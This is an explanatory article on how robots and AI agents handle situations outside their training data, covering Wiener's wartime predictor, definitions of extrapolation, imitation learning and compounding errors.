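# Extrapolation beyond training data in embodied and agentic systems

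## Background: how an acting system is trained and used

In statistics, to extrapolate is to estimate a value outside the range of known values. People, animals, robots and computer programs all must extrapolate when they act. For example, someone who learned to drive on dry roads may meet snow, and a robot that practised in one kitchen may have to work in another. In the technical literature, an agent is a system whose outputs are actions that change what it observes next. Engineers met an unusually clear case of extrapolation during the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to build a device to compute where anti-aircraft gunners should aim.

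### Wiener's predictor

A heavy shell needed twenty seconds or more to reach a bomber at long range, so the gun had to be aimed at the aircraft's future position. The simplest way to predict that position is to multiply the aircraft's measured velocity by the shell's time of flight and add the result to its present position. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, pointed out that this is exact only if the flight is perfectly straight and the instrument is perfect, whereas real pilots drift and trackers make errors. Over twenty seconds, an error of two yards per second in the measured velocity becomes an error of forty yards, the greatest distance at which Wiener counted a burst as a hit.

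Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted the record of a flight to determine the extrapolation. They took a recorded course, measured how strongly the aircraft's motion at one second went with its motion some seconds later, and computed eleven weights from these correlations. The predicted position is a weighted sum of the positions over the last ten seconds:

x̂(t+20) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t−1) + … + w₁₀x(t−10)

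The weights minimize the average squared distance between predicted and actual position. Wiener knew this was not quite the right quantity to minimize. A burst more than 100 yards from the aircraft is as useless as one a mile away, but the squared error at a mile is about 300 times larger than at 100 yards. He used squared error because he had found no manageable way to work with hits directly.

The Army's Anti-Aircraft Board supplied two recorded flights, courses 303 and 304. Wiener and Bigelow computed the weights from 303 alone and compared their method with a much cruder one, which draws a straight line from the aircraft's position ten seconds ago through its present position and extends it twenty seconds ahead: x̂(t+20) = 3x(t) − 2x(t−10). On course 303, the statistical prediction was closer at 90 of 134 points, but it gave only 43 hits to the crude method's 41. On course 304, which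 was not used to compute the weights, it gave 48 hits to 53. A later version that used both flights also gave fewer hits than the crude method, 72 to 77. Two flights are a very small sample, and Wiener wanted tens or hundreds before anyone built such a device. Still, he concluded that his method brought no practical improvement. He wrote that any statistical prediction needs the statistics to stay much alike from one course to another, and that whether they do is a question of fact. He guessed that the main problem was how much a pilot could change in twenty seconds.

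*How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) traces the word "extrapolation" from this project to the language models behind chatbots, which repeatedly compute a likely next word. Wiener's theoretical report of 1942 had the word in its title, as did a closely similar 1939 paper by the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Wiener treated both a flight path and a telephone message as a series of measurements over time whose continuation can be estimated from its past. Cao regards a chatbot's next word as another case of this, and counts the references it invents as extrapolation too. The mathematics is similar, but that alone doesn't show that language models descend from Wiener's work.

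Wiener's wartime project, as he described it in *Cybernetics* (1948), was meant to predict the path of an aeroplane, and the "missile" was an unguided shell. Cao is therefore wrong to write of Wiener's "missile guidance algorithms" and to credit the work with improving missile guidance during the war. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, reconstructed the episode from the archives. The government's fire-control committee let the contract in December 1940 and watched an impressive demonstration in July 1942. It then found that a far simpler method from Bell Telephone Laboratories was almost as good, and ended the project in January 1943. The link with guided missiles that Mindell records came after the war, when a missile researcher asked for a copy of the theoretical report and Wiener publicly refused. Another historian, Peter Galison, interviewed in Najafi and Galison (2003),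 *The Ontology of the Enemy*, adds that data from one pilot was a poor guide to another, and that the device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. The theory did eventually reach navigation. *Noise Filtering and Prediction in Biological Signaling Networks* (2016) traces it through later work by Kalman and Bucy to the computers of the Apollo space programme.

The correction matters because Wiener's shell, unlike a guided missile, could not change course in flight. Control engineers call a system closed-loop if it observes the results of each action before choosing the next, and open-loop if it doesn't. Mindell notes that until the proximity fuze arrived, anti-aircraft fire was open-loop once the shell left the gun. Its success therefore depended on the extrapolation. The fuze was a miniature radar in the shell that detonated it near the target.

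### A robot, a lemon and a plate

Suppose someone tells a robot arm on a kitchen table to pick up a lemon and place it on a plate. The robot in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) received a similar instruction, "Pick up the {object} and place it on the plate", with different objects in place of {object}.

An observation is the information the robot receives at a given moment. In *AnySlot* (2026), it consists of images from several cameras, readings of the arm's own joints (proprioception) and the instruction. The state is the true condition of everything that matters to the task, including things no camera shows, such as how heavy the lemon is, whether its skin is wet and what lies behind the fruit bowl. The action is what the robot does next. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) describes a real arm with one camera watching the scene and another on its wrist, each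 capturing 15 images a second. Each of the arm's actions was a list of seven numbers, six for the joint positions and one for the gripper setting.

A policy is a rule, usually learned, that maps observations to actions. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) writes it as π(a | h, c), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and a task context c, here the instruction about the lemon. Simpler policies replace the history with the latest observation. Many recent policies output a "chunk" of several future actions at once, and a robot that carries out a whole chunk before choosing again runs open-loop during that chunk.

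A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. At 15 observations a second, a ten-second attempt to reach for, grip and place an object has 150 steps. No two attempts are identical, so a policy in a given kitchen produces a distribution of trajectories, which depends on the policy, the physics of the scene and the cameras. Changing the policy therefore changes which situations arise, even in the same kitchen. For example, if a policy grips too hard, lemons will often slip out of the gripper.

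Now suppose that a person steers the arm through the task fifty times to train it. (The arm with the seven numbers had 203 such demonstrations, spread over four tasks.) In every demonstration, the lemon lies on the left half of the table, the plate is white, and it is daytime. These situations, and how often each occurs, make up a sample from the training distribution. When the arm is put to use, its owner has blue plates and cooks in the evening. This difference between training and use is called a distribution shift.

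A distribution can shift without anything new appearing. If the lemon lay near the table's edge in one demonstration out of fifty but lies there every night in use, the distribution has shifted even though the training data contain the case. Extrapolation is the system's response to a case outside what the training data cover. "Outside" has several exact meanings, and when the output is an action, a case can be outside in one sense but not in another.

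### Two ways to train, and two kinds of system

Behaviour cloning applies ordinary supervised learning to the demonstrations. Each demonstration is a sequence of observations paired with the actions that the person chose, so fifty demonstrations of 150 steps yield 7,500 pairs. For each pair, the policy computes an action â from the observation, and training adjusts the policy to reduce the difference between â and the recorded action a. *HyperVLA* (2025) gives the loss in its simplest form, (â − a)²; policies that output probabilities maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions instead. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, explains that nobody has to design a reward and that copying an expert lowers the risk that comes with letting a robot explore. These advantages partly account for the method's popularity. But the loss has the weakness that Wiener saw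 in his own criterion. It measures distance from the recorded actions at the recorded observations, not whether the lemon ends up on the plate, so a centimetre's error in mid-air adds as much to the loss as a centimetre's error as the gripper closes.

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical reward r, such as 1 when the lemon rests on the plate and 0 otherwise. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The objective now depends on where the lemon ends up, but somebody has to write a reward that captures the task and decide, for example, whether a lemon thrown at the plate counts if it stays there. The robot also has to make its mistakes somewhere, either in simulation or with real objects. In this "online"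 form of the method, the data come from the policy itself, so the training distribution changes as the policy improves. Mehta and colleagues distinguish it from offline reinforcement learning, which works from a fixed record of some other policy's behaviour, and from model-based methods, which try out actions on a known or learned model of how the world responds.

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on a large body of images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations, mostly by behaviour cloning. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) names RT-2 (2023) as an early effort. RT-2 output its actions as text tokens, the units in which a language model produces words. OpenVLA and π₀ followed in 2024. Such a model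 is trained on two bodies of data, and an object such as a lemon may be common in one and absent from the other. Whether the lemon is new to the robot therefore depends on which body of data is considered.

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task through repeated actions, such as using tools, software or a robot's skills. An agent asked to buy lemons might read a shop's web page, output a command to click on something, and continue from the next page it receives. The page is its observation, and the click is its action. A language-model agent can also be embodied. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a vision-language model that controls a robot arm with no training on robot actions. At each step, the model receives the camera images, a description of the possible movements, and an instruction, such as to put a banana on a plate. It then writes in plain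 text how far to shift and turn, what to do with the gripper, and whether the task is finished.

That paper calls its trials zero-shot, a term for attempts without training on the task, place or robot in question. The missing training differs between papers. *VLMs are Native Action Models* uses no robot training. *AnySlot* uses a vision-language-action model as its underlying policy, and its trials are new in how the instructions combine conditions and how the slots for the objects are laid out.

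### How acting differs from predicting

Wiener's circuit was a passive predictor when it ran on a laboratory bench. It took in a curve and produced an estimate, which had no effect on how the curve continued. When the same circuit is connected to a gun, it becomes part of an agent, and three things change.

Once a system acts, its outputs begin to affect its later inputs. Wiener observed that a pilot will fly as straight as possible until the first shell bursts, and will then probably zigzag. The preface that the fire-control committee attached to Wiener's report adds that a really deadly solution for straight-line targets would become relatively unimportant, because it would force enemy aircraft to stop flying straight. Something like this happened with the M-9, a gun director from Bell Laboratories that assumed its target kept a constant altitude. Mindell reports that enemy bombers quickly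 learned not to fly straight and level. The V-1 flying bomb had no pilot to change its course, so it suited the M-9 perfectly. A system's actions can also change its inputs when there is no opponent. If a robot touches a lemon clumsily, the lemon rolls, and the next image shows it where no demonstrator ever left one. Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that training and test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, call this assumption fundamentally untrue of the physical world, where an agent must work out whether a change in its data is noise, an effect of its own actions or a change in the environment. Even a chatbot meets a mild version of the problem, since each word it produces becomes input for the next, although its words change only the text.

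An agent can also act to gather information. If the fruit bowl hides the lemon, the robot can move its wrist camera to look behind the bowl, whereas a program that only labels photographs cannot get another view. Wiener noted that light automatic guns fired tracer, shells that leave a visible trail, so the gun served as both a weapon and an observing instrument. He doubted that an elaborate predictor was worth carrying alongside it. Agents need the ability to seek out information, according to Roy and colleagues, because the data they gather at any one time are very local. A robot may collect millions of images during a month in one kitchen, but nearly all will show the same few cupboards, and it will learn about other kitchens only if it or someone else gathers different data.

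The last difference is that an acting system's mistakes directly affect the world. A passive predictor can also cause harm when people act on its forecasts, but they can decline to do so. When the robot makes a mistake, it may have already crushed a lemon or dropped a glass. Roy and colleagues stress that such effects can be large and lasting, that the agent often has no warning of where exploring could cause serious harm, and that some accidents end all further learning because the agent doesn't survive them. Software agents run a similar risk. If a language-model agent deletes the wrong folder, there may be no backup, and a better prediction at the next step cannot restore the files.

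## What counts as extrapolation when the output is an action

Suppose the robot trained on fifty lemon demonstrations finds a lemon on the right half of the table, where no demonstrator put one. Whether this counts as extrapolation depends on what one compares with the training data, which could be the camera image, the frequency of such situations in training, or the movement the arm has to make. Researchers have based definitions on each, and these definitions disagree even about simple cases.

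### The convex hull

The geometric definition treats every training case as a point and counts a new case as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of those points, and as extrapolation otherwise. Suppose only the lemon's position varies, measured in centimetres from the left and front edges of the table, and three demonstrations put it at (10, 10), (40, 10) and (10, 40). The convex hull is the triangle with these corners, including its edges and interior. With more points, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched tight around all of them. A position is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training positions, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. The position (20, 20) is in the hull, with a weight of one third on each corner. The position (35, 35) is outside it, because it would need weights of −2/3, 5/6 and 5/6.

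Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this definition stops being informative once the data have many dimensions. A photograph does, since every pixel value is a coordinate. A point lies outside the hull as soon as there is one direction in which it goes further than every training point. With two coordinates there are few ways to be extreme, but with thousands almost every new point is extreme in some direction. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. The threshold is about 50 points for d = 20, about 670,000 for d = 50 and about eleven trillion for d = 100. (The theorem describes a limit, so these figures are only rough.)

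Real images fill very little of the space of possible images, but new ones can still fall outside the convex hull of the training images. Sliding a lemon along a line changes thousands of pixels but only one thing about the scene, the lemon's position. Balestriero and colleagues tested this kind of variation with points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through a larger space. The number of points needed to make a new one likely to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) illustrates the problem with data on a circle. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon inside the circle, so a new point falls outside the hull unless it exactly repeats an old one.

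The same happened with real pictures. For handwritten digits and two collections of photographs, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as Balestriero and colleagues included more pixels, and became negligible long before they reached the full image. The share also fell quickly when they replaced the pixels with the 512 numbers by which a trained network represents an image. On ImageNet, the larger photograph collection, 90% of test images lay inside the hull when they kept ten of those numbers, 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty. Networks that classify such photographs well are therefore extrapolating nearly all the time in this sense, so knowing that an image lies outside the hull is little help in predicting whether they will classify it correctly.

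The result is even more extreme for the lemon robot. Its fifty demonstrations contain 7,500 camera frames, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) points out that when dimensions outnumber samples, the hull is only a flat slice of the space, and a new point will almost never land in it. A little camera noise is enough to put a frame outside the hull, so the robot would count as extrapolating even if it repeated a demonstration in an unchanged kitchen.

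The definition might be refined by measuring how far a case lies outside the convex hull of the training data. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, did this for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Every test image lay outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter, while two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. Random points would lie much farther out. He therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond that scope, as when a network trained on these photographs confidently labels a handwritten digit a cat. He also warns that pixel distance can mislead, because a new background moves a picture of a cat a long way without changing the cat. For a system that acts, small pixel distances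 can mislead too. If a lemon rolls three centimetres, few pixels change, but the gripper has to close in a different place.

The hull is more useful when the coordinates are few and well chosen. Barbiero and colleagues ran three standard classifiers on 109 datasets, mostly tables of measurements rather than images, and all three did worse outside the hull. The best, a random forest, averaged 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside, where 1 is a perfect score. They add that a point just outside the hull but close to known cases can be easier to classify than one in a sparse region inside it.

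An action can be dangerous even when it lies inside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose half the demonstrations carry a lemon round the left of a fruit bowl and half carry it round the right. The straight path through the bowl is an average of the recorded paths, so it lies inside their hull. A policy trained to minimise squared error may well choose it, because the average minimises that loss.

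### Probability under the training distribution

On the statistical definition, a case is extrapolation if the training distribution gives it little or no probability. For continuous quantities such as position, the relevant measure is density, the probability per unit of area around a point. Suppose every demonstration puts the lemon somewhere on the rim of a round tray. A new position on the rim is outside the hull of the demonstrated positions but statistically ordinary, while the middle of the tray is inside the hull but has zero density under the training distribution. The two definitions disagree in both cases, and the statistical one seems right each time.

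Defining extrapolation by low probability under the training distribution has a weakness: nobody has that distribution, only a sample from it. Fifty demonstrations give some information about where lemons tend to lie, but very little about the probability density of kitchen photographs. Yousefzadeh wrote in 2021 that there were still no reliable tools for detecting out-of-distribution images. Someone also has to choose the probability below which an input counts as extrapolation.

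*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* separates covariate shift, a change in how often each input X occurs, from concept shift, a change in the probabilities of the correct output Y given X. For a robot, X is the observation and Y is the right action. If the robot sees blue plates more often than it did in training, that is a covariate shift. If its owner starts buying lemons that look the same as before but have slippery skins, the gripper must press harder, which is a concept shift. The images are as probable as they were before, so a check on how familiar the image is would miss the change in the right action.

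The same paper applies the idea of a hull to whole distributions instead of single cases. If one training set has 20% evening scenes and another has 40%, mixing them in any proportion gives between 20% and 40%. Weights of −1 and 2, which still add up to 1, give 60%. The proposed method trains a model against the worst combination, including those with negative weights, to prepare it for shifts larger than any in the data. However, the method can only exaggerate differences that the training sets already show, so no choice of weights will produce a blue plate if neither set contains one.

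### Whether a recorded movement would do

Robotics papers often report success on "unseen" tasks but define "unseen" differently. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", by what they alter. A change is visual if it alters the initial images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. Changing the tabletop colour is purely visual, rewording the instruction to "put the orange object on the plate" is purely semantic, and making the carrot heavier without changing its appearance is purely behavioural. Moving the carrot is both visual and behavioural, and swapping it for a zucchini is all three. The taxonomy divides the seven possible combinations into 22 finer axes, such as object shape, camera viewpoint and hidden properties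 like mass.

They tested three vision-language-action models on a real robot arm under 55 such changes. The policies generally performed better under purely visual changes than under those that required new behaviour, except when the camera had moved. There is also some evidence that the categories group related abilities. A model that did well on one visual axis tended to do well on the others (an average correlation of 0.84), while the correlation between axes from different categories was only 0.02. But the purely semantic axes did not correlate with each other (−0.07), and correlations based on a handful of models are weak evidence.

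In this taxonomy, a researcher picks the base task against which a test counts as new. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, compare the test with the training data directly. Their system, RADAR, uses three definitions:

- A test is in-distribution if some single demonstration matches both its opening scene and the behaviour it needs.
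- It requires visual generalisation if no demonstration matches both, but at least one recorded action sequence would be the right behaviour for the test.
- It requires behavioural generalisation if no recorded action sequence would be.

The taxonomy's example is a robot that has to put a lemon on a plate. Slightly different lighting leaves the test in-distribution. Adding objects that the arm doesn't need to avoid tests visual generalisation, and changing where the objects lie tests behavioural generalisation. The taxonomy excludes changes of wording alone because language models can handle those more easily. That choice is debatable, since the robot policies in its trials were mostly weak at semantic generalisation.

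Nobody can compare a test with a million demonstrations by eye, so RADAR works in two stages. It first passes the test's opening image and instruction through a vision-language-action model and takes an embedding, a list of numbers from the model's internal layers. It does the same for every demonstration and retrieves those whose embeddings are closest to the test's. A vision-language model then compares the test with each retrieved demonstration, axis by axis. If any of them fully matches the test, RADAR classifies the test as in-distribution. If none fully matches but at least one matches in behaviour, the test counts as visual generalisation. If none matches in behaviour, it counts as behavioural generalisation.

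For this to work, scenes that need the same movement must have similar embeddings even when they look different. In one probe, the instruction was "put utensil on plate" and the scene contained a knife. Replacing the knife with another utensil whose handle was in the same place shifted the embedding by 0.021 for a fork and 0.064 for a spoon. Moving the knife, which changed the movement needed, shifted it by 0.145. In a second probe, however, a series of visual edits ending with a granite counter shifted the embedding by 0.201, more than the 0.130 from moving the knife.

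Gao and colleagues measured RADAR's accuracy on 2,328 variations of three tasks for a two-armed robot, all with known labels. When RADAR retrieved 20 demonstrations per test, they included at least one of the needed examples over 96% of the time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro making the comparisons, the final verdict was right in 92.5% of cases for picking up and placing objects, 72.8% for unzipping a lunch bag and 55.2% for folding a dress, compared with about 33% for guessing. The model often missed subtle differences, such as a slightly larger dress. Because a single false match is enough for a verdict of in-distribution, RADAR wrongly gave that verdict to 64 tests that required generalisation, which overstated the training data's coverage.

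They also ran it on 35 tests from the earlier taxonomy study, where it agreed with the human labels 77.1% of the time. None of the demonstrations it retrieved from Bridge V2, the large public dataset behind those tests, showed the exact behaviour needed, so its labels depended on the few demonstrations the researchers had recorded for the base tasks.

The definitions also allow small variations within a "match" without specifying how small. A lemon halfway between two demonstrated positions needs a movement that nobody recorded, so on a strict reading it requires behavioural generalisation, although in terms of position it is plain interpolation. The pick-and-place experiment avoided this issue by using two set positions on each side of the plate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RADAR doesn't distinguish a minor adjustment from a very different behaviour.

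Whether an action counts as extrapolation can also depend on how one describes the movement. If a robot reaches for a lemon ten centimetres further right than in training, its sequence of joint angles is new, but its path relative to the lemon may not be. This illustrates the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that things are similar only in some respect.

### The lemon under all three definitions

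The demonstrations took place in daylight, with a white plate and the lemon on the left half of the tabletop. The table below applies the definitions to five new situations, using two versions of the hull.

| New situation | Hull of camera images | Hull of lemon positions | Training distribution | RADAR's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed except camera noise | Outside | Inside | Probable | In-distribution |
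| Blue plate | Outside | Inside | Little or no probability | Visual generalisation |
| Lemon on the right half | Outside | Outside | Little or no probability | Behavioural generalisation |
| Lemon near the table's edge, as in one demonstration of fifty | Outside | Inside | Low probability | In-distribution |
| Lemon that looks the same but needs a firmer grip | Outside | Inside | Image probable, correct action changed | Behavioural generalisation |

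The hull of camera images gives the same result for every case, so it is no use here. The statistical definition flags both the blue plate and the lemon on the right, so it doesn't distinguish them. The hull of lemon positions does, but only because it includes nothing except position, so it also misses the lemon that needs a firmer grip. The action-relative definition distinguishes them because the arm can reuse an old movement for the blue plate but needs a new one for the lemon on the right. A policy may still fail with the blue plate, since it may have learned to rely on the plate being white.

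The statistical definition works best for the lemon near the edge. One matching demonstration is enough for RADAR to class the case as in-distribution, but a policy may learn very little from one example in fifty. For the slippery lemon, the action-relative definition gives the right answer, but the RADAR program would probably give the wrong one because it uses only opening images and instructions. Gao and colleagues note that some differences in behaviour emerge only during execution. For an agent, the action-relative definition is the most informative of the three because it identifies what the data lack, but it needs to be paired with a measure of how often matching demonstrations occur.

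### Direct fit and an unfamiliar tool

Successful agents may rarely extrapolate. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains and artificial networks succeed mostly by interpolation. In what they call direct fit, a system with millions of adjustable parameters fits itself to a vast and varied sample of the world without working out the rules behind it. The system handles new cases by their closeness to old ones and fails outside the range of its experience. This failure hardly matters if that range includes nearly everything the system will encounter.

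They illustrate this with a network of about 180,600 adjustable weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. Inside that range, the network predicted new points as accurately as the true formula did. Outside it, only the formula still worked. They then changed the curve so that it varied arbitrarily beyond the original range, and trained the network on points from between −15 and 15. This time the network predicted well across the whole range, while the sine formula was useless over most of it. They argue that much of the world resembles the second curve, so sampling widely works better than inferring a rule from a narrow sample.

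Much of the apparent conflict between this view and that of Balestriero and colleagues, who find extrapolation almost everywhere, is over definitions. The sampled zone and the convex hull are the same for a single variable, but not for images. Hasson and colleagues cite a face-recognition network whose inputs have 145,200 numbers each. It learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people and recognises strangers well, although hardly any new picture could lie inside the hull of the old ones. Their "interpolation zone" makes better sense as the region that the training distribution covers densely. The remaining claim is that performance depends on how densely and widely the training data sample the surroundings of a new case. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* offers some support from simulations, which suggest that direct fit is a viable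 way to learn to see, but this evidence concerns vision rather than action.

Suppose the kitchen robot, whose demonstrations include only knives, forks and spoons, is given a pair of tongs. The embedding probe suggests that using a spoon in place of a knife would be easy. Tongs are harder because the gripper has to keep squeezing them while the arm moves, and allow for a lemon held well beyond its fingers. None of the movements recorded with cutlery would work, so this is behavioural generalisation under RADAR's definitions.

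If the robot nevertheless succeeds at the first attempt, a defender of direct fit can reply that the policy may have blended several demonstrations, or joined the squeeze from one to the carrying movement from another. RADAR's definitions don't rule this out, because they concern only whether any single demonstration would do. So success under the label "behavioural generalisation" is not enough to count as evidence against direct fit. One also has to know whether the data contain something close to tongs. A similar question was behind a recent dispute over a robot and an air fryer. If the robot fails at first and succeeds after twenty attempts, direct fit can easily explain the success. Hasson and colleagues stress that the brain keeps adjusting throughout life and that it is immediately clear whether actions such as walking or reaching have worked. But by the time the robot succeeds, the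 tongs are already part of its experience.

Extrapolation is harder when a tool breaks a regularity that all the familiar ones share. Some tweezers, for example, have crossed arms and open when squeezed. An agent that has used thousands of ordinary tongs and tweezers will squeeze them to hold a lemon, and drop it. More experience with ordinary tools would only strengthen the mistake. An agent that noticed the crossed arms and worked out what they do could use the tweezers correctly on the first try.

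Hasson and colleagues write that human thought, at its best, seeks the rules "needed to extrapolate to qualitatively novel situations". They list the development of mechanical tools among the abilities that seemed out of reach for direct-fit models in 2020. They also hold that these abilities must somehow grow out of direct fit, and that nobody yet knows how far they go beyond it. Testing this in a particular agent would require searching its training data for anything that works the same way as a given mechanical tool, then counting only the agent's first attempts with that tool.

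## Why errors grow when an agent acts on its own predictions

A robot's own mistakes can take it outside its training data, even if nothing in its environment is new. Suppose the lemon robot has learned by behaviour cloning and drifts a few millimetres to the left of every path its demonstrators took. The next camera image then differs slightly from the training images, so the next action is slightly less likely to be right. That action may move the arm further left, where the images differ even more from the training images. Engineers call this process compounding error.

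### How a one per cent error rate can ruin a task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning worsens with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, each costing between 0 (no harm) and 1 (complete failure). Let ε be the policy's error rate, the share of steps on which it picks a different action from the expert's, measured in situations that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

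J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The policy behaves like the expert until its first mistake, and the chance of making one within T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere that the demonstrations never covered, and ε doesn't measure its behaviour there. In the worst case, it makes a mistake at every step, for a total of T mistakes. Multiplying this total by the chance Tε gives an upper bound of T²ε on the expected number of mistakes.

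With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100. The total cost of a 100-step task can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true whenever T is at least 1/ε. For the 150-step lemon task, the error rate would have to be below 1 in 150 for the bound to guarantee anything, and no more than 1 in 1,500 for it to limit the expected extra cost to a tenth of the maximum.

A policy may still succeed when its guarantee is empty, because the damage depends on when mistakes happen and whether the agent can recover from them. Suppose the expert's cost is 0 and the policy has a 1% error rate on a 100-step task. If mistakes have no after-effects, one step fails on average. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the agent never recovers, about 37 steps fail on average. A policy that always gets the first step wrong but would be right in every later situation the expert visits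 also has a 1% error rate, yet it may fail all 100 steps, the most the bound allows.

The same problem occurs in programs that predict sequences when their outputs become their next inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen. For an error rate of 1%, the formula in that example gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

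### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning and then repeats three steps:

1. The current policy attempts the task and records the situations it reaches.
2. The expert gives the action that it would have taken in each of those situations.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier data, and training produces a new policy from the whole collection.

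For the lemon robot, a person would look at images of the arm drifting left and specify, frame by frame, the movement that would bring it back. The bound then becomes

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the lowest error rate that any single policy can achieve across the situations collected in all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 2, ε′ = 0.01 and T = 100, the middle term is 2 instead of 100. But if a wrong action does something no expert can undo, such as knocking a glass off the table, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. ε′ may also be higher than ε, since the policy must handle a wider range of situations.

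Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person supplied the correct steering. Adding more of the person's laps didn't help behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and gave no examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of about 1,000 images in each, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert program always jumped well before reaching one and its demonstrations never included that position. DAgger collected such positions and learned to get out of them.

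DAgger helped much less when a program's outputs had little effect on its later inputs. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. A wrong guess changed the clue but not the picture of the next letter. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can sometimes do as well using only recordings of the expert. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, that the learner uses one policy for all steps, and that the set of policies it can choose from includes the expert's. If training maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions, the bound grows only in proportion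 to T. If the total reward is also capped whatever the task's length, the bound doesn't grow with T at all.

Foster and colleagues analyze whole demonstrations instead of separate steps. A policy that always gets the first step wrong disagrees with every demonstration, so training quickly rules it out. With n demonstrations, the chance that the trained policy departs from the expert anywhere in a new attempt shrinks roughly as 1/n, whatever the task's length. For a task of T steps, one departure adds at most T to the policy's shortfall against the expert. The researchers also lengthened two simulated tasks, walking and an Atari game, and found that the shortfall did not grow. Quadratic growth is therefore a worst case, and avoiding it doesn't always require an expert who can be consulted during training.

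### Why continuous actions are harder to imitate

Counting mismatches with the expert makes sense when the actions are discrete, such as button presses. A robot arm chooses from a continuous range, so its policy may always be very close to the expert's action without ever matching it exactly. Its error rate is then 100% by the earlier definition. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that both the quadratic bound and the improvement by Foster and colleagues are therefore unsuitable for such systems. They instead ask how much small differences in action can grow.

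Errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems that are stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them. They proved that there are tasks on which an imitator's error in use over H steps is at least about 1.05^H times its achievable error on the expert's data, up to a constant factor and a ceiling. The value of 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 1,500 for 150.

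The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, if the resulting policy is "simple". A policy is simple if it uses only the current state, its average action changes smoothly with that state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has a state with two coordinates, x and y. Around the resting point, the demonstrations show y varying while x stays at 0. The expert responds to y in the same way in both systems, and this response cancels y's effect on x. Once the learner copies it, x changes as follows at each step, where a is the strength of the learner's own response to x:

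- System 1: new x = (1.25 + a) × old x
- System 2: new x = (−0.94 + a) × old x

x shrinks in system 1 only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in system 2 only if a is between −0.06 and 1.94. These ranges don't overlap, so every choice of a makes x grow in at least one system. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.16, makes it grow by about 9% a step in both. Each expert uses the right value for its own system, but a learner can't infer that value from the demonstrations because x is always 0 in them.

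Without any action, System 1 is stable only because y pulls x back. The copied action cancels that pull, so partial imitation removes what kept the system stable. The first small displacement comes from another region of the state space, where the right action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but the learner would no longer be imitating the expert.

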